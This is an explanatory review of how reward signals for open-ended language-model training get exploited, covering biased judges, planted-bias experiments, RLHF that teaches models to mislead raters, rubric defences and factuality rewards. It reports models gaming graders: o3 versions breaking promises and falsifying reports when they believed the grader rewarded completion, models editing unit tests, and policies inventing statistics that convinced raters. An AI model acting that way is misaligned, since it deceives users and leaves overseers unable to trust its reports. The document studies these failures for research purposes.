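GPT-4 rated the trained model close to a model 24 times its size, but people rated its answers 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale than before training. That is a large drop, although they rated answers to only 150 questions. The reward model and GPT-4 overrated the same thing, so checking one against the other would not have exposed the problem.

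DeepSeek took precautions against this bias. The preferred and rejected answers used to train R1's preference reward had similar lengths overall. When GPT-4 Turbo compared R1's answers with those of other models, DeepSeek gave it only the final summary from R1. Chatbot Arena publishes a ranking with style control, which separates the effect of length, formatting and tone from that of content. A week after its release, R1 shared first place in that ranking, which suggests that its popularity was not due to presentation alone.

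Some habits appear during training even though the scorer doesn't reward them. After Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with a reward model, 70.6% of its answers began with "Sure!". When they rewarded similarity to reference answers instead, 51.6% began with "Certainly!", although that word appeared in under 1% of the references. They think GRPO amplified a slight tendency Qwen already had, much as random rewards increased its use of Python.

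### Planting a bias and watching a policy find it

Real judges have several biases at once, and nobody can observe the true quality of an open-ended answer, so it is hard to tell which bias a policy is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

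One definition of reward hacking is a rise in the average bias term while average true quality stays level or falls. Gao and colleagues showed for learned rewards that independent noise alone can't make quality fall, so the bias is the danger.

Wang and colleagues used two judges to make the bias visible. One scored each answer against a rubric, and this score was treated as the answer's true quality. The other added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. An answer with a rubric score of 0.4 and the feature earned 0.9, more than an answer with a rubric score of 0.8 and no feature. The four features were particular words, warm good wishes, praise of the answer itself and a particular layout. Qwen3.5-27B acted as both judges. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on either instruction-following tasks or health questions, rewarding one feature per run, for eight runs in total.

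In six of the eight cases, the policy exploited the bias. Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the gap between the two scores had passed one threshold and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers had passed another. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

| Task | Feature rewarded | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Hacking began at step | Benchmark score after training |
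|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | | | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Health | None | | | 47.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |

The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench, the benchmark for instructions, and 42.8 on HealthBench, the benchmark for health. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers before any hacking. For example, if 20% of good answers and 32% of poor answers praise themselves, the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.32/0.68 = 0.47, so the ratio is 0.25/0.47 = 0.53. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

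Policies found a reward bias sooner when the feature that earned the bonus was already correlated with good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for quality also reinforces such a feature, so the policy produces it, and earns the bonus, more often. The pattern held when they changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.

Self-praise was the feature that policies found last, and it did the most damage. It had the lowest odds ratio in both tasks, and the models rewarded for it finished about 10 points below those trained without an added bias. This fits the conditional advantage that Egashira and colleagues measured in their arithmetic experiments, where rewarding a feature of poor answers tended to do more harm than rewarding a feature of good ones. Six runs are too few to establish either pattern firmly.

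Once hacking began, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one with the layout bias. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for that layout, it succeeded in only 66% of attempts, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. They think the feature was too rare in the two runs without hacking for the policy to discover it in the time available. A short run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

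General benchmarks did not always show the damage. The model rewarded for self-praise on instructions scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, while the model trained without the bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model comparing the answers was biased toward the same habits.

They also tested whether a language model could detect hacking from the training logs. Their agent could read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the two judges' separate scores. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed, counted how often the change appeared and narrowed down when it began.

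| Detector | Runs detected, out of six | Average error in the starting step |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built agent, better version | 6 | 20 steps |
| General coding agents | 6 | 33–70 steps |
| Monitors that read each step's reasoning in isolation | 3 | 72–100 steps, where they detected hacking |

Self-praise in a single answer can look like mere confidence, but it is easier to recognise as a trick when it recurs across many answers. All six runs contained hacking with one planted bias, so these figures don't measure how often the detectors would raise false alarms or how well they would separate several biases. The rubric judge used as a stand-in for true quality also had biases.

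### Wrong answers that people accepted

Human raters have limited time and may rely on the same clues as biased judges, so they may not be a good safeguard against them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's judgements, and a policy trains on its predictions.

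For the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the second task, a similar-sized model wrote programs. Raters in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests, so the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each problem.

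Wen and colleagues then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers to 250 questions per task. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
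|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, raters were wrong more often than chance. They tried just as hard, since readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, accuracy rose and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less.

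The raters' comments help explain the change. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending option A and end by defending option B, and this incoherence helped people notice the mistake. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent, their fallacies were subtler and their invented evidence was more convincing. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

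After RLHF, the programs were harder to read but passed the tests that raters were likely to write. In one example, only the program written after RLHF passed all of the rater's tests, but it passed just 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before RLHF.

### Stories cut short

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these findings and concluded that the conditions were not ordinary, although the findings had become a common example of ordinary RLHF going wrong. In the reading task, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the policy saw only the beginning of each, cut to fit a limit of 482. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the passage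 at all.

Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before choosing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the original set-up, it stayed near 50% while the reward rose. When they kept the newer model but withheld the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing story therefore explains why the policy failed to learn, but the original decline in accuracy also depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

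The critique covers less of the programming task. About a third of that task's problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming training, the run with the task-specific reward model, or the study with human raters. Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, because people with little time can't check long texts either.

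The raters still made mistakes, but the objection changes what those mistakes are evidence for. The policy usually lacked the information to determine which answer was right, and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the policy could gain mainly by becoming more persuasive. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to RLHF with adequate information, but a better guide to training on fluency or confidence alone, where the scorer never compares an answer with anything outside it. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

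### Style with a reference answer

Style also matters to readers, because an explanation they can't follow is of little use to them even if every statement in it is true. Two scorers have improved open-ended writing without checking each fact, and both compare the policy's answer with a reference answer to the same question.

Li and colleagues built the first, PrefBERT, a small model with 150 million parameters. It takes a reference answer and the policy's answer and predicts a rating from 1 to 5, which is converted to a reward between 0 and 1. They trained it on about 19,000 rated examples. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on this reward, its average answer grew only from 194 to 258 words, and people rated 51.0% of its answers 4 or higher, up from 37.8%. The trained model followed instructions such as "explain in 2 sentences" more reliably and wrote more cohesive prose. It also used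 headings and lists far more often, which raters found easier to read.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Li and colleagues report an overall human rating of 3.36, up from 3.21, but their averages for the three sets of questions are all between 3.5 and 3.6. An overall average can't be lower than all of its parts, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

The second scorer is BLEU, a formula that researchers have long used to evaluate machine translation. It measures how many of an answer's sequences of one to four words also appear in a reference:

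BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on. B lowers the score of answers shorter than the reference. It is 1 for an answer longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the reference's length and c the answer's. If an answer is half as long as the reference, B multiplies its score by 0.37.

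Chang and colleagues found that BLEU, given five reference answers per question, matched people's choices on Chatbot Arena 74.2% of the time, nearly as often as the large reward models did. They then used BLEU as the reward for GRPO on 5,000 instructions, mostly writing tasks. Qwen2.5-7B's average on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 when trained on a reward model and 35.3 when trained on random rewards. In mathematics, Qwen had improved merely from being trained, but the random-reward result shows that this doesn't explain its improvement here.

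A language model scored those benchmarks, so its preference for certain styles may have affected the scores. Two other checks are more reassuring. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and judged the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the one trained on a reward model in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. The BLEU-trained model also made more accurate claims on two of three sets of factual questions and did about equally well on the third, although the measure didn't test whether the claims answered the question.

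Unlike a fluency rule, these scorers compare each answer with a reference specific to the question. An answer about the wrong subject may be in perfect English, but it will share few phrases with a good reference. The comparison is still crude, and it can score a wrong answer above a correct one. If the reference is "The twelve pens cost £8 in total", the wrong answer "The twelve pens cost £24 in total" has a BLEU score of 0.49 because it shares most of the reference's phrases. The correct answer "You would pay £8" gets 0 under the plain BLEU formula because it shares no sequence of two or more words with the reference.

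BLEU does poorly on mathematics because one symbol can decide whether an answer is right and equivalent answers can look quite different. In an essay or explanation, facts and useful phrases are spread over many sentences, so one mismatch matters less.

The references must also be good. With a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU agreed with human judgments more than 72% of the time. With a single reference from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it agreed 60.9% of the time, less often than always picking the longer answer.

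## What do developers reward when there is no answer key?

A request for a poem or for advice about a job usually has no reference answer. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, have both described using a language model to score responses to such requests.

| Model | What programs score | What scores answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Mathematics with a definite result, code | A reward model built from V3 itself |
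| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Reasoning questions, format, language | Two learned reward models, for helpfulness and safety |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Tasks with right and wrong outputs | K2 itself, comparing pairs of answers using rubrics |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Results of reasoning and tool-use tasks, length, language | A reward model with a rubric for each prompt |

### A helpfulness score for 400 steps

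DeepSeek-V3, the chat model that DeepSeek released shortly before R1, was trained with a reward model. For questions with a correct answer that could be worded in many ways, the reward model judged whether the response matched that answer. When there was no correct answer, as in creative writing, it scored the response using only the question and the response itself. To reduce reward hacking, DeepSeek trained the reward model on examples that included the reasoning behind each score.

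DeepSeek also had V3 judge its own answers to open-ended questions and took a vote among its judgements. On RewardBench, which tests how often a judge picks the better of two answers, voting among six judgements raised V3's score from 87.0 to 89.6. The largest gain was in reasoning, while the score for ordinary chat stayed at 96.9. Voting can remove a judge's random errors, but not a preference that all its judgements share.

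For R1, DeepSeek trained a new helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers to questions that did not involve reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes such models as a way to capture human preferences, but the model DeepSeek-V3 chose the better answer in each pair. It compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1. Random ordering reduces any advantage an answer gets from being shown first, but if each order is a coin flip, about one pair in eight will appear in the same order all four times. DeepSeek matched the preferred and rejected answers for length but describes no comparable step for confidence or tone.

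The helpfulness model scored only R1's final summary, so that the score would interfere less with the reasoning. A separate safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, scored the reasoning as well as the summary. On a general question, R1's reward was the score from one of these models plus the format and language rewards. None of these rewards compares the answer with a known correct one.

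R1's second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general questions and preference rewards only in the last 400. It found that more steps with the preference reward "may lead to reward hacking", and cites the run in which performance on Codeforces fell as the helpfulness reward rose. DeepSeek does not identify the bias responsible. The evidence is also indirect, because the helpfulness model was not meant to measure programming. The run shows that programming got worse, but not whether the answers to general questions did.

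R1's scores before and after the whole second stage give a fuller picture.

| Benchmark | How it is scored | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | A language model compares answers | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | A language model compares answers | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| Codeforces rating | Tests of programs | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AIME 2024 | Answer key | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| SimpleQA (facts, English) | Answer key | 24.9 | 30.1 |
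| C-SimpleQA (facts, Chinese) | Answer key | 66.9 | 63.7 |

Programming scores improved this time, probably because R1 was also rewarded for accuracy on reasoning questions. The gains on the two benchmarks judged by a language model were much larger than the changes on the factual tests, where one score fell. Some of the Arena-Hard gain may come from learning to write answers that such judges score highly, since DeepSeek-V3 had used Arena-Hard's own prompt format to choose between answers in the training pairs. Arena-Hard's judge was a different model, GPT-4 Turbo, but the two models could share biases. The scores also don't show how much of the change came from the last 400 steps and how much from the first 1,300.

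### From a single score to a written rubric

By December 2025, DeepSeek had changed how it scored answers to general questions. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company used a generative reward model, which writes out an assessment instead of only producing a number, with a separate rubric for each prompt. Programs still scored reasoning and tool-use tasks, with a reward for the outcome, a penalty for length and a reward for keeping to one language.

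DeepSeek also merged all of these tasks into one stage of reinforcement learning, which ran for thousands of steps. V3.2 may therefore have trained on a judge's scores for much longer than the 400 steps in R1's training. DeepSeek says it merged the stages because models tend to lose earlier skills when they train on one kind of task after another, so the merger isn't evidence that rubrics had solved reward hacking. The shortcomings it lists for V3.2 are narrower general knowledge than the leading closed models, heavy token use and weaker performance on the hardest tasks.

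Another change reduces the influence of small proxy rewards. Like Dr. GRPO, V3.2's version of GRPO does not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers are all wrong and one has a tenth of its text in Chinese, that answer gets an advantage of −0.075 and the others get 0.025. Under R1's formula, the advantages would be −1.73 and 0.58.

DeepSeek-V4 followed in April 2026. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, reports that a generative reward model replaced single-number reward models for hard-to-verify tasks. This reduced the need for human labels, though DeepSeek still needed rubric-guided evaluation data. BestHub's *Why DeepSeek‑V4 Took Twice as Long* adds that the reward model writes a detailed report based on a predefined rubric. V3.2 already had a generative reward model with rubrics, although both sources present this as new in V4.

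The rewards in V4 affect the final model indirectly. According to its model card, DeepSeek trained separate specialists with fine-tuning and GRPO, then combined them by distillation, which trains one model to imitate others. If a specialist learns a habit that its judge overrates, the combined model could copy it without ever being scored by that judge.

### Kimi K2 as its own judge

In its announcement of K2, Kimi gives mathematics and competition programming as typical verifiable tasks, and writing a research report as one usually considered non-verifiable. *Kimi K2 Post-Training*, a tutorial from the hosting company centron, says that simple rules gave verifiable tasks, including safety, a score of 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. But *Kimi K2*, a set of notes on Moonshot's report, says that a judge model decided the safety scores by applying a rubric to each exchange,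 so a reward of 1 or 0 can be a language model's opinion even when it looks like the output of a program.

For creative writing and other subjective tasks, K2 judged its own answers. Moonshot first fine-tuned it as a critic on public and in-house preference data. K2 then answered a wide range of prompts, and, as *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) describes, another copy of K2 compared the answers in pairs. It used three sets of criteria:

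- core rubrics, which cover clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity
- prescriptive rules, which forbid opening with praise or justifying the answer's own merits
- rubrics written by people

The prescriptive rules target habits known to cause trouble, such as self-praise, the planted bias that did the most damage in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. But an answer can follow these rules and still be wrong. The advice to hold ice against bare skin for an hour could be clear, conversational and free of praise. A critic that rewards clear and direct answers may also score a confident answer above one that expresses doubt, even when the doubt is justified.

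Moonshot's main safeguard is to keep training the critic on verifiable tasks during policy training, using answer keys to improve its judgement even on questions that have none. This should help if learning to recognise wrong calculations and faulty code also makes K2 better at recognising false claims in an essay. It would help less with matters of taste or facts that K2 has not learned.

*论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese guide to K2, lists four stages of post-training for Alibaba's Qwen3, including GRPO and distillation. These methods can work with almost any reward, so the list doesn't show what Qwen3 was rewarded for on open questions.

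### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

In most of the reward hacking experiments described so far, a policy could stumble on a behaviour that earned reward, and training would reinforce it. A capable model might instead work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

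Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that acts to get reward behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intent whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. They used training documents because a model might disbelieve such a claim in a prompt or recognise it as a test.

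The measure is

R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

where R is how often the model uses feature f. If the first copy uses f in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. The opposing preferences matter because a model told only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing.

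The features were matters of style with no correct answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

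They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any authority. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on short Python problems, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises.

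In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then faced a task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken, grader believed to reward completion | Promises broken, grader believed to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

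Each set of documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion did not make it less honest. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it keep most of its promises. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. A developer who saw only the honest behaviour could easily mistake it for a commitment to honesty.

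Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with unit tests. Both had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. When the models chose between two ways of building a list, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the test-editing version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points compared with 2. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

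These results don't show that rewards without an answer key cause more reward-seeking, because the study did not compare kinds of reward. Redwood's models learned reward-seeking from unit tests, which are a form of answer key. The study also didn't measure behaviour in advice or creative writing. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, which were mostly short programming problems. The rise during training comes from a single run, and fine-tuning on invented documents might have changed the models in unintended ways.

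Two of the eight policies in Wang and colleagues' experiments never exploited the planted bias, probably because they rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance. A policy that can infer its judge's preferences might find such a feature much sooner, which would make the judge easier to exploit. A check against a correct answer gives the policy less to infer, as long as the policy can't tamper with the check.

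### What closed developers disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their leading models, but some of what happens in their training is public. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. They also cite Anthropic's reports that, early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers. A monitor of that model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

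These findings are about how models behave towards graders, not how the developers score a poem or a piece of advice. Outsiders can't tell from them how much of the reward for o3 or Claude came from programs, rubrics or learned models, or how long each was used. They also can't tell whether either company limits preference rewards, as DeepSeek did for R1, or has its models judge themselves, as Moonshot did.

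## Which reward designs stay closer to correctness?

Developers have two broad ways to make a reward harder to exploit. They can change how training uses the judge and rubric they already have, or they can add outside information, such as a source document, a web search, an expert's marks or a program that checks proofs. Outside information takes more resources to get, and for many tasks it doesn't exist.

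### A different rubric at every step

A policy trained on a fixed rubric can find one cheap way to satisfy a criterion and then use it in every answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to prevent this by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. As before, c is the judge's verdict on a criterion and w is its weight. If m is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out, the reward is

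r = (m₁w₁c₁ + … + mₖwₖcₖ) / (m₁w₁ + … + mₖwₖ)

Within a step, the method scores all answers to a question on the same criteria, because GRPO compares them with one another. It always keeps at least three criteria. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. Under the full rubric, both lead by 4 points. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both lead by 2 points on average, but the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, so its standard deviation is 2, compared with 1 for the second answer. This noise should slow the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion more than it slows broad improvement, though Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

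They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, marked answers to separate test questions from HealthBench's hard set for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Without dropout, the score GPT-4o-mini gave the 8-billion-parameter medical model climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter models, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

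| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout raised late scores by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, mostly by slowing the decline. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping 60% in medicine gave a late score of 27.7%, slightly worse than no dropout, probably because too few criteria remained to cover what matters. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a group's answers gave an even lower late score of 27.0%.

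Many rubrics repeat the same requirement across several criteria. If three such criteria each have a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a block. This raised the largest models' late scores by another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

These figures come from single training runs, except those for the medical model with 4 billion parameters, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with half of the criteria dropped. Its late scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the run without dropout. The two runs with the same settings differed by 3.1 points, more than the 2-point gain in the table, so the medical result is weak evidence. The science result is more convincing because the gain is larger and late scores also rose in both smaller models.

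Dropout can't correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things. The rubric for the sprained ankle has five criteria, and dropping two of them can produce ten different rubrics. The long answer with the harmful advice about ice scores higher than the short, correct one under nine of the ten.

*Rubric Curriculum RL*, a 2026 conference paper, also keeps changing the reward during training without using outside information. It introduces criteria gradually and has the judge compare answers in pairs instead of scoring each one. Its models kept improving past 1,000 steps, while models trained with other methods stalled or collapsed within a few hundred. Human readers preferred its stories to the original model's about 70% of the time. Readers' preferences are close to the quality developers want in stories, but they are a weaker guide to whether medical advice is correct.

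### Attacking the rubric before training

Another approach is to repair the rubric itself. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of a question about the capital of France. A rubric that checks only for "Paris" gives full marks to an answer that places Paris in Asia. Their method, RubricArmor, searches for such gaps before training begins:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the defect.
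2. A separate model marks the answer against the rubric. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge that doesn't see the rubric decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model rewrites the rubric. The change stands only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves.

The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change.

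On nine sets of paired answers, rubrics written directly by a model scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time. Repairing the rubrics raised this to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. The repaired rubrics reached only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing a flawed answer. They were hardly longer than the originals, so the gain came from better criteria rather than additional ones.

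Three small models trained on repaired rubrics did better than models trained on other rubrics in 13 of 15 comparisons. Their scores on HealthBench's hard questions also rose, although none of the training questions came from that set.

| Model | Accuracy, before | After | Completeness, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 19.7 | 20.0 | 11.1 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.4 | 23.8 | 13.6 | 18.4 |
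| Qwen3-4B | 31.8 | 35.0 | 23.3 | 25.9 |

Completeness rose more than accuracy in the first two models, but accuracy did not fall in any of the models. This is a better outcome than Mahmoud and colleagues found, though the rubrics, judges and training questions all differed.

RubricArmor requires many model calls for each question, although developers need to run it only once. A single model served as the attacker, the quality judge and the repairer, so it could fix the rubric about Paris only because it could already locate Paris correctly. It would miss any error that it shares with the policy. If it wrongly flags a sound statement as a defect, the repaired rubric may penalise correct answers.

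Some developers rewrite rubrics during training instead. According to *Rubric Armor*, Rezaei and colleagues derive new criteria by comparing the policy's answers with reference answers, while Ding, Huang and colleagues train a rubric writer alongside the policy. This lets developers respond to tricks that nobody predicted, but only after the policy has begun using them, and it adds rubric writing to every training run.

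### A judge that can read the source

The judge may not know the correct answer, and the rubric's author may not either. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) gave the judge a passage containing the relevant facts. They took passages from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents collected by a US government office, and used a language model to turn them into questions, each with a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question, while the judge also received the rubric and the passage. For example, if the passage states that a seal failed at 80°C, an answer of 60°C should lose marks however confident it sounds.

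Training with GRPO raised the policy's score on new questions of this kind from 26.1% to 71.7%. Fine-tuning on written answers from the same documents reached 41.8%. But GPT-OSS-20B was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge overrates.

Tests with answer keys are better evidence. The score rose from 25.2% to 33.9% on the main GPQA set of science questions and from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA-Diamond, its harder subset, but by less than 3 points on each of two mathematics benchmarks. GPQA questions have four options, so the untrained model did no better than guessing, and part of the gain could come from presenting answers in the expected form. Bhattarai and colleagues report only one training run, in which the judge had the passage, so the experiment doesn't show how much the passage contributed. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics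 written from reference answers worked better than those written without them, which gives some reason to expect that the passage helped.

Each training step required 2,048 judgements, which took up most of the running time. The judge can check only what the passage covers, and any mistakes in the passage carry over into the reward. Bhattarai and colleagues advise against the method where quality depends on the whole answer and can't be divided into criteria, or where only experts could write those criteria.

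### Checking every claim

An answer can make claims that no passage or rubric covers. VeriScore, a factual accuracy measure, splits an answer into claims, searches the web for evidence about each, and uses a language model to judge whether the evidence supports it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used it as a reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* to reduce the unsupported claims that reasoning models make. On six benchmarks, VeriScore rated 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims as supported, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model.

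A policy can raise an answer's precision, the share of its claims that are correct, without learning any facts. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and 15 are correct. To avoid dividing by zero, Chen and colleagues calculate precision for the reward as F/(T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total, so this answer earns 15/21 = 0.71. If the model leaves out its ten most doubtful claims, six of which were correct, it earns 9/11 = 0.82. If it keeps all 20 and adds ten safe, correct claims that the user didn't ask for, it earns 25/31 = 0.81.

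Chen and colleagues saw both kinds of evasion. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the most precise of ten answers to each question, precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. In an early experiment with reinforcement learning, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

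Their full reward has three parts:

F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × b

The second part rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims. The third part is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful. In it, b is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights of these two parts. The table shows averages over the six benchmarks. A different judge, GPT-4o, made the comparisons in the last column.

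| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
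| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In these runs, rewarding precision alone did not shorten answers. The model added true but less relevant statements, and rewarding detail encouraged it to add more. Rewarding both gave the highest precision in the table and the least helpful answers. A reward for accuracy therefore needs to be combined with a reward for completeness that measures how well the answer covers the question, since the number of true statements is easy to inflate. The relevance check measured this well enough for Chen and colleagues to give detail no weight in their main model.

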